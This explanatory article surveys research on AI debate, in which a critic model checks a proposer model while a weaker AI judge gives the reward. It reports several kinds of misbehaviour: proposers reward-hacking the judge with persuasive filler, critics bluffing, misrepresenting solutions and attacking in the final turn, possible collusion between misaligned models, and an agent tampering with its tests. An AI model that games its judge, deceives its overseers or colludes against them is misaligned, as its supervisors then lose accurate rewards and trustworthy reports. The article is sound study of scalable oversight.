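Training is expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to predict its effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That came to more than 50,000 texts per problem and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results. The researchers could then simulate stronger or weaker training by calculating what would happen if each side picked the most successful of several texts.

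Suppose the judge is 90% sure that a wrong program is correct and 80% sure that a correct one is. Without a critic, selection favours the wrong program. If the most damaging critiques lower the judge's confidence to 20% for the wrong program and 60% for the correct one, selection favours the correct one. The critic can make the judge less confident in both programs, as long as confidence in the wrong one ends up lower.

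The main results cover 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming problems, selection without a critic made the judge more confident and the chosen programs worse. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and debate raised it further. On the proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy, and letting the proposer think longer worked better than debating.

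An ordinary critic helped about as much as the most damaging of ten critics. This result fits poorly with the theory, which relies on both sides arguing as well as they can. A follow-up analysis found that most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's reactions to many ordinary critiques, and picking the harshest ones added little in most settings.

The critics' limits may explain part of this. Stronger selection did help on five of the ten programming problems, because the best critiques contained an input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the best critic couldn't find such an input, and stronger selection made things worse by favouring critiques that merely sounded good.

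One successful critique also shows that a critic can win with an argument that is partly wrong. The problem was equivalent to asking how long a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The critic picked a star with two points, noted that the program's answer was 6 steps, and said the correct answer was 4. The judge became almost certain that the program was wrong. It was, but the correct answer is 5, because the walk needs 1 step to reach the first point and, on average, 4 more to reach the other.

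Selection can only choose among things a model already says, while training can gradually teach it to say things it almost never said before. Selection also treats each problem separately, so it can't show whether a model would learn one trick that fools the judge on every problem. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges both limits. It also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

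### Training on mathematics problems

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much stronger model at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the reward. The debaters were copies of a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training.

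The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them by itself. The debaters started slightly below that level but overtook the judge early in training, so for most of the experiment a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

In each debate, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic wrote a short critique. Both could reason privately first. The judge then gave eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. If six of them favoured the proposer, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model learned both roles at once. For comparison, the team also trained one proposer without a critic and another rewarded using the true answers.

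| Source of the reward | Highest proposer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they concede that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison uses three training runs without a critic, four with a critic, and only one with true answers.

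### Why a reliable judge matters more than two points

Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept increasing. Accuracy levelled off near its peak when there was a critic.

This difference matters more than the two points because the researchers needed the true answers to find each run's peak, and a developer without them doesn't know when to stop training. Stopping too late can lower accuracy by far more than two points if accuracy falls after the peak, but it hardly matters if accuracy levels off.

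Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. If TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts and FN the number of correct ones it rejects, the coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

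In the example at the start, the coefficient is 0.61 before training and exactly 0 once the proposer has learned to fool the judge, because the judge then accepts 90% of both right and wrong solutions. Judge accuracy is still 66% at that point, which makes the judge look better than it is. In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic but remained stable much longer with one.

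Without a critic, the proposer learned to add text that was meant to influence the verdict but did nothing to solve the problem. Within the first 30% of training, one such trick was appearing in about 90% of its solutions, and by 60% it was in nearly all. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A proposer that faced a critic still took shortcuts, but didn't develop the same tricks.

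Such tricks also carry over easily from one problem to another. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, the model that learned from true answers did noticeably worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The judge's rewards differed less between the two. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A model could therefore learn to fool the judge everywhere from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool.

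Other attempts to protect the judge failed. The proposer hacked the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. Making the proposer write short, numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking.

Debate was more stable but took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. The team had also cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training stable. Smaller updates would presumably slow hacking too, so slower training may explain some of the difference in stability. But when the team matched earlier and later versions of the debaters against each other, neither side seemed to improve much after about 40% of training. This suggests that accuracy levelled off because learning had slowed, not just because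 the experiment ended too soon.

In preliminary tests, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's results suggest otherwise, since its ordinary critic was enough. The results may differ because a proposer in training eventually learns what a frozen critic misses, while selecting among 50 existing solutions rarely uncovers it. Neither experiment was designed to test this.

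### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

In another experiment, the Google DeepMind team prevented the judge from reasoning privately and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then barely solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters.

Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed this, and letting the proposer rebut the critique slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single critique. The rebuttal didn't help with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already stable.

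In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, rebuttals barely mattered when the debaters were untrained. They did help in training, but only when the judge was weak enough to need them.

The rebuttals were not always clearly reasoned. Both debaters used emphatic formatting, and the proposer accused the critic of misconduct. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without a rebuttal. A false accusation may do less harm when the judge also sees a denial and has to check which is right.

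### Debaters who start out with instructions to mislead

The team also told the proposer to give a wrong answer and make it convincing. At first it complied, sometimes so clumsily that it revealed its instructions in the solution. Its accuracy therefore started much lower than usual. During training, it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy reached a peak similar to the usual one.

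This fits the central claim of debate, since it was easier to win by giving the right answer than by defending a wrong one. However, the proposer also recovered without a critic, so the test doesn't show that debate made it honest. As before, adding the critic raised the peak and made the judge more reliable. With the weakened judge, the proposer reached roughly the usual debate peak even when the critic was also told to mislead, although the judge's verdicts were worse.

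Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. Training can easily remove the effect of an instruction, but a model that had acquired its own goal might behave well during training and still keep that goal.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that two already misaligned models could cooperate to deceive the judge. They propose starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to do this, and they mainly hope to prevent misalignment from developing. If training repeatedly rewards a coding agent for tampering with its tests, for example, the agent might learn a more general disregard for what its users want.

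### When the critic hacks the judge

In the same study's preliminary runs, which had no word limits, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

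The main experiments succeeded because the team limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for longer ones. All three limits gave similar accuracy, though the critic was more aggressive at 150 words and occasionally dominated. These results therefore support debate with a restricted critic, but they don't show that competition between the two sides is enough to keep the judge reliable.

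A word limit also restricts honest critics. In one debate, the critic needed only a few sentences to explain that the proposer had assumed a value that no solution could reach. An explanation of a subtler mistake might not fit within the limit.

Restricting length didn't make the critic honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. Later it rarely did, because it was rewarded only for defeating the proposer. A critic instructed to attack ended up behaving the same way. With the normal judge, the critic pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over the wording of the problem. With the weakened judge, it mostly bluffed, often by misrepresenting the solution or the problem, and the judge often believed it.

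The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before responding. It can choose the attack most likely to work, while the proposer must write a solution that will survive any attack.

Another team found a similar problem earlier in 2026 when it trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to debate competition mathematics problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Proposer accuracy rose further with a critic than without one, though not as far as with true answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms. In debates with four turns, it learned to approve of the solution at first and attack it in the final message, when the proposer could no longer reply.

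After about 50 steps of training on these longer debates, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly. The team published results from only one random seed and had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, so it presented the gain in proposer accuracy only as an early sign that the method might work. It thought the judge hacking might be the more important finding.

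Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, and that the other team had to limit the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. The models, judges and problems all differed, so nobody knows why one judge held up better than the other.

### How a misleading critic can train an accurate proposer

A proposer can improve while the judge gets worse because reinforcement learning of this kind usually compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The judge doesn't have to be right most of the time, as long as it gives correct solutions higher rewards than wrong ones.

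Compare two bad judges, and suppose that 70% of the solutions they see are correct.

| | Fooled by the proposer | Fooled by the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 90% | 2% |
| Judge accuracy | 66% | 43% |
| Advantage of a correct solution | None | 18 points |

The first judge is right more often than the second, but it gives the proposer nothing to learn from. The second judge is wrong more often than right, but it is still ten times as likely to reward a correct solution as a wrong one. A critic that attacks every solution can therefore be useful, as long as its attacks work better on wrong solutions than on correct ones.

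This advantage disappears if the critic becomes so successful that the judge rejects every solution. Correct and incorrect solutions then earn the proposer the same reward, so training no longer favors correct ones. This would explain why accuracy collapsed in the runs without word limits.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a highly motivated defence lawyer, whose job is to make the strongest case whatever the facts. In their plan, developers discard the critic after training, so its arguments matter only for how they affect the proposer.

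That effect may go beyond accuracy. A proposer who faces false accusations may learn to write solutions that are harder to attack but not necessarily correct or clear. The plan also works only if the developer discards the critic. Someone who wanted to run full debates after deployment, for example to catch a model doing something harmful, would need critiques that the judge could trust.

### Rewarding the critic for the truth

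One remedy is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the right verdict. Developers can do this only for questions with known answers, but they might train a critic on those and then use it on others.

Kenton and colleagues tried the first step. They kept a fixed set of solutions and trained the critic in two ways. In one, they rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether each solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the truth, which meant defending correct solutions and refuting wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

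The critic could therefore learn to recognise the truth more easily than to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade, but they didn't investigate further. Either problem would limit what debate can achieve, since even a critic that recognises the truth and argues for it may fail to convince the judge.

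Their rules may have made this harder, because the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning. An answer can be right even if the critic exposes a mistake in the middle of the solution, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself to be sure. But in the prime-counting game, a single exposed error settles the dispute.

### Tasks without checkable answers

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, developers can reward correct answers directly and don't need debate. They would need it for tasks such as judging a long research project or deciding whether code is easy to maintain. People are often too slow to supervise such work, because a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of words or word fragments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current AI models to judge the next generation, while people design the rules of debate and audit the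 results.

A mathematics problem has one right answer, and even a weak judge who suspects that a critic is bluffing can check the steps of the solution by redoing a calculation. A judge deciding whether an essay is insightful or a research plan is promising may have nothing comparable to check, and Kenton and colleagues warn that the judge may then find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. The judge in their main experiment could also solve two thirds of the problems alone, and it shared the training and design of the models it was judging. Neither will be true of people who supervise work far beyond their own abilities.

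The results would also be harder to measure. Without known correct answers, experimenters can't calculate proposer accuracy or see whether the judge is getting worse. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest replacing the correct answers with the judgments of a more powerful model that takes no part in the training. But a more powerful model can be wrong in the same way as the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained against a small reasoning judge, with no critic, learned to write deceptive answers that much stronger judges also scored highly. In a debate experiment that relied on a more powerful model in this way, a proposer that had learned to deceive both models would look like one that had learned to do the task.
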